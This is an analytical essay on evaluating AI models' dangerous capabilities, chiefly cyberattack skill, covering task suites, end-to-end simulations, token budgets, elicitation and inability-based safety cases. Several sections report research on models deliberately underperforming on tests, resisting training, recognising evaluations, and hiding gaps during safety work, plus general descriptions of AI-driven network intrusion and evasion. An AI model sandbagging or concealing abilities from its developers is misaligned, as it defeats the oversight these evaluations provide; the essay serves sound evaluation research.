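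GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though it had nearly completed the earlier simulation. An end-to-end test can therefore go out of date too, and near-success on an easy network is poor evidence about a harder one. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

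The two successful models also showed how one skill can make up for the lack of another. As Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before. If a task list tests whether a model knows the standard tool for a job, a model that can write its own tool may fail that test and still complete the attack.

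Even so, Zero Energy leaves out some of what an attack requires. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The test therefore provides little evidence about breaking in from outside. Its network had automated controls, but no security team monitoring it and responding. The Last Ones had no active defenders either, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

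Both simulations therefore omit stealth, which may be one of the models' weaker skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes separate tests of evasion, on which GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent. GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all the other tests, often by a wide margin.

Adding a few stealth exercises to the narrow tasks would fill only part of this gap. If nobody is monitoring a network, the quickest way to explore it may be to try every machine at once. That earns full marks on an exploration task, but in a real company it might alert staff, who then close the route the attacker needs ten steps later. An evaluation can reveal this drawback only if the same run includes both the exploration and the response to it.

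### Do task scores overstate or understate the risk?

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* proposes a way to organise tests around this problem. The benchmark uses attack trees, which are diagrams of the different ways to reach an attacker's goal and what each step requires. It distinguishes three levels of evaluation:

- A task-level test measures one ability, such as writing a piece of code.
- A path-level test follows one branch of the tree through several steps, so it also measures planning and memory.
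- A campaign-level test simulates a whole attack with several possible routes, obstacles and uncertainty.

AISI's narrow tasks belong to the task level. The Last Ones is closer to a path because its designers built the route into it, while Zero Energy is closer to a campaign. Irregular's own scenarios include both monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive. AISI's networks have neither. Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces the people and defences in a real company.

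Irregular argues that task-level tests conceal integration failures "and therefore underestimate operational risk". The first half of that claim is well supported, but the conclusion does not follow. If a model does well on separate tasks but fails to combine them, its task scores make it look more capable of a whole attack than it is. Concealing such failures would normally lead evaluators to overestimate the present risk.

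Irregular's later results can help test the claim.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent on network attack tasks but succeeded in only 27 per cent of whole scenarios, so the task score would have been a poor guide to its performance on scenarios. That difference alone doesn't prove that the model had trouble combining its skills, because a chain of 21 independent tasks, each with a 94 per cent chance of success, would succeed about 27 per cent of the time.

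GPT-6 Astra's results are more informative because that explanation no longer works. It never failed the single tasks in network attack or in finding and exploiting flaws, but it still failed 41 per cent of its attempts at the scenarios. These failures may come from weak evasion, from scenarios that demand harder versions of the same skills, or from interactions between skills, and we can't tell from the published scores how much each contributes. The model succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, so its failures on those nine reflect poor reliability rather than a complete lack of any skill it needed.

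Task scores understated how fast the models were improving. Between the two models, the score for network attack tasks rose six points to its maximum, while success on the scenarios more than doubled. An evaluator who followed only the network attack score would have thought little had changed. Irregular's conclusion is therefore right about progress, but its argument about hidden failures implies that task scores overstate what any single model can do.

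The right level of test also depends on who the attacker is. Irregular distinguishes expert operators, who use models to produce tools and work faster, from people with minimal knowledge, who leave the planning to the model as well. An expert can choose the route, remember the passwords and correct the model's mistakes, so task scores are a reasonable guide to what the model adds. They are likely to overstate what it adds for a beginner, who depends on it for the whole attack. A low score on whole scenarios may reassure a developer about beginners, but it is weak evidence about how much the model would help experts.

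### Where the chains break

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an open benchmark from Fudan University, looks more closely at where models fail. One set of tests covers breaking into web applications, with 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real programs. The other covers spreading through a network after gaining access, with 156 machines in eight simulated networks. The researchers gave six AI systems three attempts each. GPT-5.5 did best, averaging success rates of 16.1 per cent on the web tests and 31.7 per cent on the network tests. GPT-5.5 is several releases old, so the causes of failure are now more useful than the totals.

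The team repeated the tests with two levels of hints. For web applications, it first revealed which pages contained vulnerabilities and then what type each one was. For networks, it first supplied a map and then details of specific weaknesses. With the fullest hints, GPT-5.5's success rates rose to 33.0 and 46.3 per cent.

Each hint effectively supplies one component of the attack, so the improvement shows how much that component was limiting the whole. Telling the systems which pages to look at raised success on the web tests by as much as 22 percentage points, which suggests that finding the right page was a major bottleneck. A map of the network helped several systems very little because they still had to decide where to go and connect the steps. Even when told about specific weaknesses, GPT-5.5 failed more than half of the network tests.

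One cause was that the systems chose badly between branches. Only 43 of the 156 machines were part of an attack route, and the systems wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. Another cause was that they failed to collect or carry forward information they needed. In one test, systems took control of a company's internal wiki but did not search it thoroughly for the login details that led to the next machine. A test that covered only taking over the wiki would have recorded a success.

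The systems could recover from some setbacks. When antivirus software removed their malicious code, they could alter it and regain access. In one attempt GPT-5.5 failed to break into a machine with a standard tool, and in another it wrote its own program and succeeded. But the systems did not recover consistently across attempts. They also repeatedly triggered honeypots (decoys that alert defenders) and left warnings in the logs. Some of the networks had a simulated defender who reacted to suspicious activity, so unlike AISI's simulations, this benchmark could partly measure how much attracting attention hinders an attack.

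### Is joining skills one ability?

If combining skills were a single general ability, evaluators could measure it once with harmless tasks and add it to every list as another component. For example, they could ask a model to organise a conference and use the result to judge how well it could carry out a network attack.

There is some evidence for a general ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and calculated from METR's results that the figure for software tasks was 4.2 months. We would expect similar rates if both depended on the same underlying skill at long tasks. However, the two fields overlap heavily, and developers may just be training models for both. The cyber estimate also comes from the narrow tasks, so it doesn't directly measure how well models combine different skills.

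The wiki failure, by contrast, suggests that specialist knowledge matters. A model needs a good memory to keep track of passwords, but it also needs to know that company wikis often contain them. An experienced security tester would know to search there first, but being good at organising a conference would not teach a model to do so. Liu, Dai and colleagues also tried PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, on the failed cases, and it failed too. Better general scaffolding or a specialised agent may therefore not be enough if the model does not recognise which information matters.

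A model's ability to recover from mistakes also depends on the field, because errors take longer to show up in some fields than in others. A computer usually reports a failed command within seconds, and the model can try again. In a laboratory, cells may look healthy for several days after a fatal mistake. A model that is excellent at correcting code has had little practice with errors that take a week to appear.

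Only some of the abilities needed to combine skills are probably general across subjects. Keeping an accurate record over many steps appears to need little specialist knowledge. Sinha and colleagues measured errors in this ability using only a running total. Choosing between approaches and recognising mistakes seem to depend much more on the subject, so evaluators would have to test them separately in biology, cybersecurity and AI research.

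A low score for combining skills, like a low score on any other step, would barely change an average. Reporting the result of an end-to-end test beside the separate scores is more useful, because evaluators can use a large difference between them to decide what to investigate.

### When others supply the missing parts

Attackers can divide the work between models. Suppose that one model finds software flaws 90 per cent of the time and stays hidden 10 per cent of the time, while another finds flaws 10 per cent of the time and stays hidden 90 per cent of the time. If an attack needs both skills and they are independent, each model alone succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Together they could succeed 81 per cent of the time if they pass the work between them perfectly, and 65 per cent if one handover in five fails. Two developers who each tested only their own model would both report a low risk.

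People can also supply parts, but working with a model creates its own interactions. In an earlier experiment at RAND, a research organisation, novices and more technical users attempted hacking challenges with chatbots from August 2025. Almost nobody solved the harder challenges in the eight hours allowed, and AI help made no statistically significant difference. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than 20 dollars.

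The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only minimally, to get around processes that had stopped responding. A person using a chatbot has to copy commands, describe errors and decide what to try next, so information can get lost at every exchange. An agent does all of this directly. That may explain much of the improvement, but the models were also newer, and Sperisen and colleagues did not test the 2025 models as agents. The challenges were separate exercises on systems that nobody defended, so the result shows that beginners can now get past some components but does not show that they can complete a network attack.

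RAND also observed one model using progress that a different model had left on the target system, which saved it time and money. Neither model had to plan this. A half-finished attack can supply the steps the next attacker is missing, so a model that can't break into a system by itself may still do damage in one that somebody else has already broken into.

Tools and scaffolding supply parts too. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, which discusses an espionage campaign that Anthropic had reported, concludes that a general model with ordinary security tools and the right scaffolding can cover much of the work of an advanced intrusion team. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk, because attackers use a model together with its tools and the software that runs it. Booz Allen sells cyber defence, so it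 has an interest in that conclusion, but the need for every step to succeed supports the general point. A tool that reliably performs a step the model is weak at can make a whole pathway feasible without any change in the model.

Tests of such combinations are still rare. Irregular acknowledges that its scenarios do not yet fully cover several models coordinating their actions, and nobody could test every possible combination of models, tools and people. A partner may also become available only after the evaluation. Suppose a model fails only because it is bad at staying hidden, and six months later another developer releases a free model that is good at it. The first model's test results will stay the same, but it will be able to contribute to more dangerous attacks.

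## Telling a missing component from poor elicitation

A failed task has at least five possible causes, and evaluators usually need a further test to find out which one applies. For example, a model may fail a simulated attack because evaluators stopped the simulation too early. If they then add a task for the step where the model stalled but keep the same limit, the model might fail again for the same reason, and they would learn very little.

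| Possible cause | Further test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the skill | Train it on many good examples | The score stays low, and evaluators have ruled out the other causes |
| The prompt, tools or budget were too weak | Repeat the task with better tools and a larger budget | The score rises |
| The model refused | Read the transcript, then test a version trained not to refuse | The score rises once the refusals stop |
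| The model underperformed on purpose | Train it on one correct example, or repeat the task without signs that it is a test | The score jumps |
| An earlier step blocked it | Start the model just after that step, with everything it should have collected | It completes the rest |

None of these tests is conclusive by itself. For example, training can teach a new skill as well as reveal an existing one, and a new prompt may improve a score by preventing refusals.

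### Refusal or inability

Anyone can download and retrain the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss, so before its release in 2025 the company's researchers retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

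One of their tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20 per cent, and the version of gpt-oss meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. The researchers then trained the model to comply with unsafe requests and to get better at biology. After that, it almost never refused, and it outscored the experts. Part of the gain came from new skill, but reading the original zero as a lack of ability would have been a serious mistake.

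Other low scores reflected real weaknesses. The model remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training in that skill. In cybersecurity it had never refused, so removing refusals could not help. Training on 264 hacking challenges raised its success rate on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, its success rate was zero per cent without hints. Training it on a stronger model's solutions, or letting it choose the best of several actions at each step, added at most four percentage points.

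The transcripts helped explain why. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to weak general skills as an agent rather than to gaps in its security knowledge. A list of components written by security experts could easily leave out time management, which was one of the things holding the model back. Those scores are long out of date, but the order of the checks is still useful, with removing refusals first, then training on the task, and then reading the remaining failures.

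Refusals can also come from classifiers, which are programs separate from the model that screen requests and answers. AISI has disabled classifiers, among other safeguards, in its cyber tests.

### Too small a budget

AISI summarises results on its narrow cyber tasks with a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For these estimates it stops each run at 2.5 million tokens. In its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million, and it expects performance would still improve with more.

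AISI keeps the lower cap partly so that it can compare new models with old ones. The cap also keeps the horizon measurable. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that there are too few failures to estimate a limit. Capped results can rank the models, but they understate what each could do under a higher cap.

A low token cap greatly understates what models can do. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the estimated time horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because the longest task in the suite takes an expert about 12 hours. The lower cap also makes progress look slower. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher cap.

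A token cap affects the longest tasks most, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a person longer. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. No model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulation, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Evaluators can therefore include a long task in a suite and still learn nothing about whether models are capable of it, if the cap is too low for any model to finish.

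AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With the 50-million-token limit, a run cost about 10 dollars on average and never more than 60, which attackers can easily afford.

Evaluators can check whether a budget is large enough by looking at whether the score is still rising when the run stops. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measure this with the slope at the end of the curve, where y is the percentage of tasks solved within a given budget:

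slope = [y(full budget) − y(half the budget)] / log₁₀ 2

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 is treated as a plateau. If a model solves 60 per cent of tasks with 25 million tokens and 61.5 per cent with 50 million, the slope is about 5, so the model has not reached its limit at 50 million tokens. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models examined were still improving at that budget.

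The benefit of a larger budget varies greatly between subjects. The table shows the average gain for six models when McFadyen and colleagues used larger budgets than published tests normally allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
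| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks showed small gains partly because their budgets were already generous. On HealthBench, by contrast, results barely changed even though the budget rose more than 600-fold. But counting the best of a model's repeated answers instead of its first raised the HealthBench success rate by 14 points. McFadyen and colleagues therefore warn that a flat curve can reflect how evaluators ran the test as well as a real limit of the model.

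Feedback also affects how well a model scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. Attackers can often see at once whether a break-in has worked, so a cyber test that gives no such signal may understate what a model could do for them.

Better tools can matter more than a larger budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of software flaws of a common type. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try again. An evaluator who had seen only the first result might have concluded that the model lacked the skill.

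How hard evaluators should try to elicit a capability depends on the threat model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse, evaluators need to be better than potential attackers at getting results from a model. That standard is fairly low if the attacker is an untrained amateur, like the novices who struggled to get good answers in the laboratory trial, and much higher if the attacker is a government with its own AI specialists. For a model that acts by itself, the relevant limit is what it can do with its own abilities, which may be more than any evaluator has elicited.

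### A step that hides the steps behind it

AISI's Cooling Tower simulation shows how a failure can leave a skill unmeasured. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of system that runs physical equipment. The simulation also has ordinary IT sections. The first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in those, so it was never tested on the industrial steps it didn't reach. AISI cautioned that the result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

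A later checkpoint completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Its success rate on the industrial sections, among attempts that reached them, could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if all ten got past the IT sections, to 100 per cent, if only three did. We also can't tell whether the first checkpoint already had the same industrial skills, because the later one may have improved at both the IT and industrial sections.

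Evaluators could find out by starting both checkpoints at the first industrial step. This test would also be more relevant to some threat models. An insider who already has access to the control system does not need a model that can get through the IT sections, so the first checkpoint's failure is almost no evidence about how much it could help them.

### Training a model to reveal what it can do

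When better prompts and larger budgets don't help, evaluators can train the model on the task. To test how well this works, they need models whose hidden abilities they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

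On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so such a large improvement is strong evidence that the model already had the ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. When the examples came from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the hidden level, however many the researchers used.

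Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scores well. This requires a way to score the attempts but no worked examples. It recovered most of the ability in programming but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it hardly ever produced a good answer, so training had little to strengthen.

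These were small models that followed a simple rule, and Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked later.

### Underperforming on purpose

A password-locked model stands in for a more worrying possibility, that a model might recognise a dangerous-capability test and deliberately do badly. Researchers call this *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether evaluators would notice it. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks. The other three were harmless, though some had odd habits intended to arouse suspicion. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming.

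That team first spent 160 hours of staff time reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly: it missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, while random guessing would have got two or three.

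Training on a single correct example of a task nevertheless restored full performance on that task in both of the models that had been deliberately underperforming. The team ran out of time to try this on one of them and confirmed it only afterwards. Harmless models sometimes improved after training as well, by about 10 percentage points in two cases, so an improvement could mean either deliberate underperformance or ordinary poor elicitation.

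The size of the improvement was also a poor measure of how much ability a model had been hiding. Oak, one of the underperforming models, gained about 35 points from training on a set of hacking challenges, but only 13 when it received its password. Much of the gain from training must have come from something other than the ability that the password unlocked. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now, developers train models on the tasks in the evaluation whether or not they suspect hidden ability. This is sensible for estimating danger, since an attacker can use an ability regardless of why it was hidden, but it doesn't show whether a model is deceiving its developers.

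Later work gives mixed evidence on which kinds of training reliably recover hidden ability. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then failed to recover the models' hidden ability, but ten steps of training on good examples raised accuracy on a set of biology questions from 80 to 98 per cent. Another approach is to change the model directly. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that switching off selected attention heads, the parts of a model that relate one piece of text to another, recovered more hidden ability with almost no loss of normal performance.

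In all these experiments, researchers created the underperformance on purpose. A model that underperformed without being trained to do so would have to recognise that it was being tested, decide to do badly and act on that decision. Earlier studies had found that leading models can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated. Jang and colleagues found that models could reason explicitly about holding back if they had enough information about their training, and did so more often when they discovered that information themselves than when the researchers provided it. The models could plan to hold back, but were less inclined to act on such a plan. In late 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that models without special training probably could not hide underperformance reliably, but they could offer no strong assurance of this.

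Evaluators can look for the effect of test awareness by giving a model the same questions twice. In *Propensities Please* (2026), one version includes a note presenting the questions as a dangerous-capability evaluation, and the other contains only the task. A model that does much worse with the note probably has more ability than it showed. Evaluators can therefore find evidence of underperformance without knowing the model's full ability, but only if the model does well on at least one version. If it fails both, it may lack the skill, or it may have recognised the plain version as a test too.

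### When the list and the elicitation are both at fault

Poor elicitation and a missing component can together hide the same danger. Suppose that stealing a company's data requires a model to break in and then stay hidden, and that success at each is independent. With a large token budget, a new model breaks in 90 per cent of the time and stays hidden 80 per cent of the time. With a small budget, these rates fall to 30 and 20 per cent. If staying hidden is not on the list, the evaluators assume that the new model succeeds at it 10 per cent of the time, as the previous model did. The table shows what they would estimate for the whole theft.

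| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Staying hidden is not on the list | 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% |
| Staying hidden is on the list | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% |

If the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of success, only evaluators with both the full list and the large budget will find that the model has crossed it. Evaluators who start with neither and then fix one of the two will see the estimate rise to 6 or 9 per cent. They may reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that they have solved the problem and that the model is still below the threshold.

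In the top row, even perfect elicitation on the listed tasks could raise the estimate only to 10 per cent, because the assumed figure for staying hidden would not change. Completing the list but keeping the small budget would produce two measurements that are both too low.

Training does not solve this problem either, because evaluators have to choose what to train on. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their cybersecurity training set included many cryptography challenges but no examples of undiscovered flaws in real software. Such gaps can matter, as they did with Oak, which held back only on the hacking challenges. Training it on other tasks did nothing to restore its performance there, so the second team judged it harmless. Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that training in one field often unlocked capabilities in others, but evaluators can't count on this with a model that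 underperforms selectively.

Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about abilities that no human has. Evaluators can collect examples of known types of software flaw and train a model to exploit them, but they cannot do this for a type that nobody has discovered, even if the model could find it. The less familiar a danger is, the less likely it is to be on the list, and the harder it is to write examples that would elicit it.

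Deliberate underperformance could also leave the task list incomplete. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous ability in a test from one that holds back on safety work, such as reviewing code for vulnerabilities. The second is difficult to catch because the overseer usually has no correct answers to check against. If developers asked such a model to check a threat model for omissions, it could fail to report a missing component that it knew about, and no amount of elicitation on the listed tasks would reveal the gap.

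## What failed tests can prove

Developers often cite failed tests as evidence that a model is safe. This is an *inability argument*: the model is safe because it fails tests of what the harm would require. In full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The threat model contains every serious pathway to the harm.
2. Each pathway needs certain components.
3. The task suite measures those components.
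4. The evaluators elicited the model's best performance.
5. On every pathway, the model failed at least one component.
6. Therefore, the model cannot cause the harm.

Test results directly support only the fifth premise. Developers have to defend the other four by other means, such as expert opinion or experiments on people, but often leave them unstated. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* points out that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe implicitly makes this argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such an argument for a current system but does not claim that it would be sufficient or sound.

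### A worked example from cybersecurity

Engineers in other industries write such arguments down as *safety cases*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and a safety case should stay up to date for the system's whole life.

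*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and repeatedly splits this into narrower claims until test results can support them. At each split, the developer must also claim that the narrower claims together cover the broader one. The template includes *defeaters*, reasons a claim could be false despite the evidence for it.

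| Part of the template | What the developer must show | One defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Types of attack | Neither conventional nor novel attacks pose an unacceptable risk | Novel attacks may do harm before anyone can react |
| Risk models | The developer chose the right attackers, methods and targets | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| Tasks | A model that fails them could not give the attacker the ability in question | Evaluators may favour tasks that the model does badly |
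| Elicitation | The evaluators got the model's best performance | Some attackers may have better training data |

In the worked example, the developer must show that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. One suite of hacking challenges tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. The tasks are adequate if failing *either* suite means that this risk model is of no concern. That would be true if the attacker always needed the model's help with both steps. But an attacker can also look up a published flaw and exploit it at an organisation that hasn't installed its updates, so a model that is very bad at finding flaws could still help with the attack.

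The template handles missing pathways by putting every attack that does not resemble a known one into a category called novel attacks. This makes the list complete by definition, but nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of. For these attacks, the template therefore replaces the inability argument with a plan to respond. The developer promises to watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline quickly if necessary. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model and can't effectively recall one that people have already downloaded.

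To keep the number of tests manageable, Goemans and colleagues recommend evaluating at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. They argue that if an AI model cannot enable even these, it is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. This argument holds only if tasks that are easy for people are also easy for AI models. A model that can't guide a beginner through a simple attack might still save an expert weeks of work on a difficult one.

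The template also assumes two completeness claims without evidence: that evaluators have considered every relevant aspect of the tasks, and that they have considered all the main causes of poor elicitation. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for such arguments. They suggest giving each claim a probability instead of treating it as true. If the five premises above were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59 per cent. If any premise were false, the model might still be safe, but the argument would not have shown it.

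### Missing components and missing pathways

If a pathway truly needs a component and the model fails the test for it, any untested components on that pathway do not matter, because they could only make it harder. An examiner who knows that someone cannot swim doesn't need to test their cycling to conclude that they cannot complete a triathlon. But the failed test proves very little about whether someone can reach the same outcome by any means, because another pathway may not need that component.

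This can be written as an upper limit on the chance that one attempt causes the harm, if the attacker may combine every available pathway:

P(harm) ≤ m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ + u

Here, each m is the model's success rate at the weakest tested component of one listed pathway, and u is the chance of success by a pathway that is not on the list. If there are three listed pathways, with weakest tested components at 1, 2 and 1 per cent, the limit is 4 per cent plus u. Untested components on those pathways cannot raise the limit, but if u is 20 per cent, the limit is 24 per cent. More tests of the listed components would make the 4 per cent more precise but would provide no information about u.

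Failing a test of one component limits what a model can do in a full attack only if that component is necessary and no easier in the real attack than in the test. Both conditions can fail if a tool, another model or a human partner can do that step. An argument that a model can't carry out an attack must therefore specify the attacker's resources as well as the model's abilities.

A failed test also doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate is below:

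1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Twenty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of almost 14 per cent. Evaluators would need 29 consecutive failures to rule out the 10 per cent threshold in the insider example from Gekker and colleagues. They would need 175 to rule out 1.7 per cent, the rate at which Irregular considers a challenge practically solved if attempts are cheap. These numbers apply only to the task as the evaluators ran it, so they don't account for poor elicitation.

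### Arguing from high scores to danger

The reverse argument is that the model can cause the harm because it passes the tests of the components. Its weaknesses are almost the opposite of the inability argument's.

| Fault in the evaluation | Argument from failure to safety | Argument from success to danger |
|---|---|---|
| Missing component | Harmless if the model fails another necessary component | Can defeat the argument |
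| Missing pathway | Can defeat the argument | Harmless, because one working pathway is enough |
| Poor elicitation | Can defeat the argument | Harmless, because the model is better than its score |
| Another source for a failed step | Can defeat the argument | Harmless, or makes the danger greater |
| Errors that appear only when steps are combined | Usually harmless | Can defeat the argument |

In the data theft example, a model that averaged 90 per cent on the eight listed steps had less than a 2 per cent chance of completing the theft, because the list omitted two difficult steps. High scores on individual steps are a good reason to investigate further, but they do not show that the model is dangerous. A successful end-to-end test is much stronger evidence, though it can still mislead if the simulation leaves out something that real targets have.

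An incomplete task list is better for showing that a model has a dangerous capability than for showing that it lacks one. Suppose a list covers one pathway to harm thoroughly and omits a second. If the model can complete the first, the omission hardly matters to a decision about safeguards. If it fails the first, the decision may depend entirely on whether it can complete the second.

### The case for justifying every assumption

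*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers who rely on tests to show safety should have to state and defend the assumptions behind them. It identifies three assumptions for existing models: the threat model is comprehensive, the test tasks are valid stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and elicitation is adequate. A stand-in is valid for showing safety only if a model that fails it would also fail the dangerous task, so it is invalid if there is an unexpected way to do the dangerous task without being able to do the test task.

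Barnett and Thiergart think these assumptions may be defensible for misuse by people, at least in principle, but evaluators would have to understand the possible attacks at least as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to defend the assumptions for a model acting on its own, because the model might find routes that no human would. Their companion paper gives the example of a language model that is also trained on genetic data and recognises biological threats that people miss.

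The companion paper also argues that tests are better at finding danger than excluding it. If a model completes a task, evaluators know that it can do at least that much. If it fails, better tools or further training might make it succeed. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might learn a missing component while it works, from its prompt or the results of earlier steps, so a model that narrowly fails every component could become good enough at all of them. They conclude that current methods cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

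Failed tests provide some evidence about the upper limit of a model's ability, especially if scores stop rising with larger budgets and training on good examples doesn't help. A model that still fails after all this is less likely to have the skill than one that failed a single quick test, though its failures may not prove inability. Passed tests are also weaker evidence than they first appear when evaluators test only components, because passing a component task sets a lower limit on the model's ability at that component but not on the whole pathway.

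Promises about future models require further assumptions. Developers often look for *precursor capabilities*, simpler abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. Precursors give a warning only if the dangerous ability requires them and they appear early enough for someone to act. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently guarantee either condition.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions with justifications, that outside experts review both, and that development stop if the justifications are inadequate. Since they believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified well, applying this rule strictly would halt much of advanced AI development. People who reject that outcome can still support publishing the assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*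 (2026) also recommends that developers state what a successful attack would require, which vulnerabilities are in scope and which attackers' intentions they are considering.

Publishing a detailed list of pathways may give attackers ideas. For this reason, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) withholds details of the biological threat models the company prioritised. Barnett and Thiergart accept some secrecy, but when details are kept secret, the list's completeness depends on the experts allowed to see them.

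### The case for bottlenecks and safety margins

A developer could reply that deciding whether to release a model does not require proof. If the model is far below the level needed at a well-chosen bottleneck, the remaining risk may be low enough to accept. The AI Security Institute considers the inability argument good evidence for systems with low enough capabilities, but holds that confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, so that a model could improve somewhat after the test without becoming dangerous.

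This reply is strongest when the failed component is one that every pathway would need, including pathways nobody has listed. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested in 2023 could not reliably recover from ordinary mistakes. Any route to surviving without human help would involve mistakes, so this failure was evidence against unknown pathways as well as known ones, and it lowered u in the formula above.

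Such evidence becomes harder to get as models improve. Once a model can plan, use tools and recover from errors, its remaining weaknesses tend to be more specialised, such as difficulty staying hidden in a network or judging whether an experiment will work. A specialised weakness blocks fewer pathways, so the same numerical margin can provide less protection against a newer model than against an older one.

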